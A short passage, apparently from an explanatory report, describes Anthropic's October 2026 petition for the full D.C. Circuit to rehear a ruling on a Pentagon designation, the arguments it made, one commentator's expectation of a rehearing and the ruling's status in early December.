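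On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the Pentagon skipped the advance notice Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. In early December the September ruling still stood, so the designation under the 2018 law remained in force even though the California court had struck down the other designation.
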